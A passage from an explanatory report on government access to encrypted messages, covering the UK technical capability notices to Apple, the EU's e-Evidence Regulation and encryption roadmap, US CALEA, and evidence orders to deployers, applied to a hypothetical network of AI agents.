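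This broad definition has less effect on small operators. According to the explanatory note to *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, the government cannot impose the duties relating to interception or equipment interference on an operator that neither serves nor intends to serve more than 10,000 customers. It can still require such an operator to be able to supply communications data, such as who contacted whom and when. The note refers to customers, so a network that carried messages for a million agents belonging to 500 companies would probably fall below the threshold. Operators that provide a telecommunications service only as part of banking, insurance or other financial services are exempt from all these duties.

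### The notices to Apple

The best-known use of this power concerns stored data. With Apple's Advanced Data Protection, only a user's own devices hold the keys to most of the data in iCloud, including backups and photos. Without it, Apple keeps the keys and can decrypt the data when it receives a lawful request.

In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had given Apple a notice, and Apple stopped offering the feature to new users there. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that, according to a court filing, the order would give access to the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported a new order, issued in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed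 iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the new order applied only to British users.

Apple challenged both in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. According to the judges in the current case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty have a separate claim, together with two individuals.

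Until November 2026 the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed, telling the tribunal that even confirmation would damage national security. On 19 November the tribunal rejected this argument and confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that newspaper reports based on government sources came from authorised briefings, so confirmation would tell hostile parties little that was new. They accepted that publishing the notice's full content would do harm.

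The ruling leaves open whether the notice is lawful, a question the tribunal expects to hear in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act does not allow the government to regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice only required it to "maintain the ability to do so".

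New users in Britain still cannot turn the feature on. Apple says existing users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but as of late November it had set no deadline. The restriction therefore affects British users in general, whether or not anyone suspects them of a crime.

The case also bears on the sixth principle. Levy and Robinson wanted transparency and expected the details of any scheme to become public anyway. The signatories of the open letter predicted that Britain would use the Act's secrecy rules to hide its demands. The government's attempt to keep even the existence of Apple's first claim secret fits that prediction. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the Home Secretary produced no assessment showing damage from the disclosures the tribunal had allowed in April 2025.

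### The European Union's roadmap

The European Union has no equivalent of the British notice. In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap on law enforcement's access to data, but it is a work programme and places no duty on any company. A duty to provide access would require separate legislation. The Commission planned a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, to identify and assess ways for investigators to gain lawful access to encrypted data while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. It also planned to explore measures by 2027 to make cross-border interception more efficient, and to support new decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030.

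The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, deals with stored data. It lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce or preserve electronic evidence. The provider must hand over the data it holds, encrypted or not, but the regulation does not require it to decrypt them. National law still largely governs live interception.

This regulation could apply to a company that carries messages between agents. It covers electronic communications services, which under EU telecoms law include transmission services for machine-to-machine communication. It also covers many online services that store or process data for their users. If the operator of Buyer's network received such an order, it could produce its traffic records and any ciphertext it had kept. The price of 40 euros would remain unreadable unless the operator also held the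 group's keys.

### CALEA in the United States

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 is the main US statute on building interception into networks. It requires telecommunications carriers to be able to isolate a customer's communications and deliver them to investigators with a court order. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband internet providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network.

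Under CALEA, a carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications, or ensure that the government can, unless the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. An operator that supplied MLS software but held no keys would meet only the first of these conditions. The statute also does not authorize law enforcement agencies to require a particular system design or prohibit a feature, so they could not use it to demand a ghost.

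A company that carries agents' messages would probably be outside CALEA's interception duties. The statute exempts information services, which include software-based services for sharing data among computing devices that the senders or recipients control. Congress wrote that definition for email and similar services, but it describes a SLIM node fairly well. The underlying broadband provider remains subject to CALEA, but it could give law enforcement Buyer's traffic only in encrypted form.

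Other powers do not have the exemption in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Under the federal Wiretap Act, a court that authorises interception can order a communications provider to give technical assistance. It is less clear whether such an order could make a provider rewrite its software, because CALEA's limits apply to duties under CALEA. The Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, a 2020 Senate bill, would have required large technology companies to be able to decrypt data for investigators with a warrant, but Congress did not pass it.

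### Orders to a deployer

Investigators who want to know what Buyer agreed to can serve the retailer with a court order or a subpoena for its own records, and the retailer can produce Buyer's endpoint log. This is simpler than adding a ghost because it requires no change to MLS, no false key and no hidden function in anybody else's software. It also works for old messages if the retailer kept them, whereas a ghost could read only new ones.

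Such an order alerts the retailer to the investigation, which a ghost is meant to avoid. If the authorities suspected the retailer and the manufacturer of fixing prices together, they might not trust either company to preserve its log. They could approach the haulage firm instead, since Shipper received the same messages, but that wouldn't help if the two suspects had used a separate group without Shipper.

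The model provider is another possible source if it has kept the text it processed. The British definition of a telecommunications service includes helping to create, manage or store communications, so the government could argue that it covers a company whose model writes an agent's messages. A cloud company that stores the retailer's logs and holds the keys to them could receive an order too. Apple stores ordinary iCloud backups and holds their keys in the same way, and Levy and Robinson mentioned cloud backups in 2018 as a possible way around a locked device.
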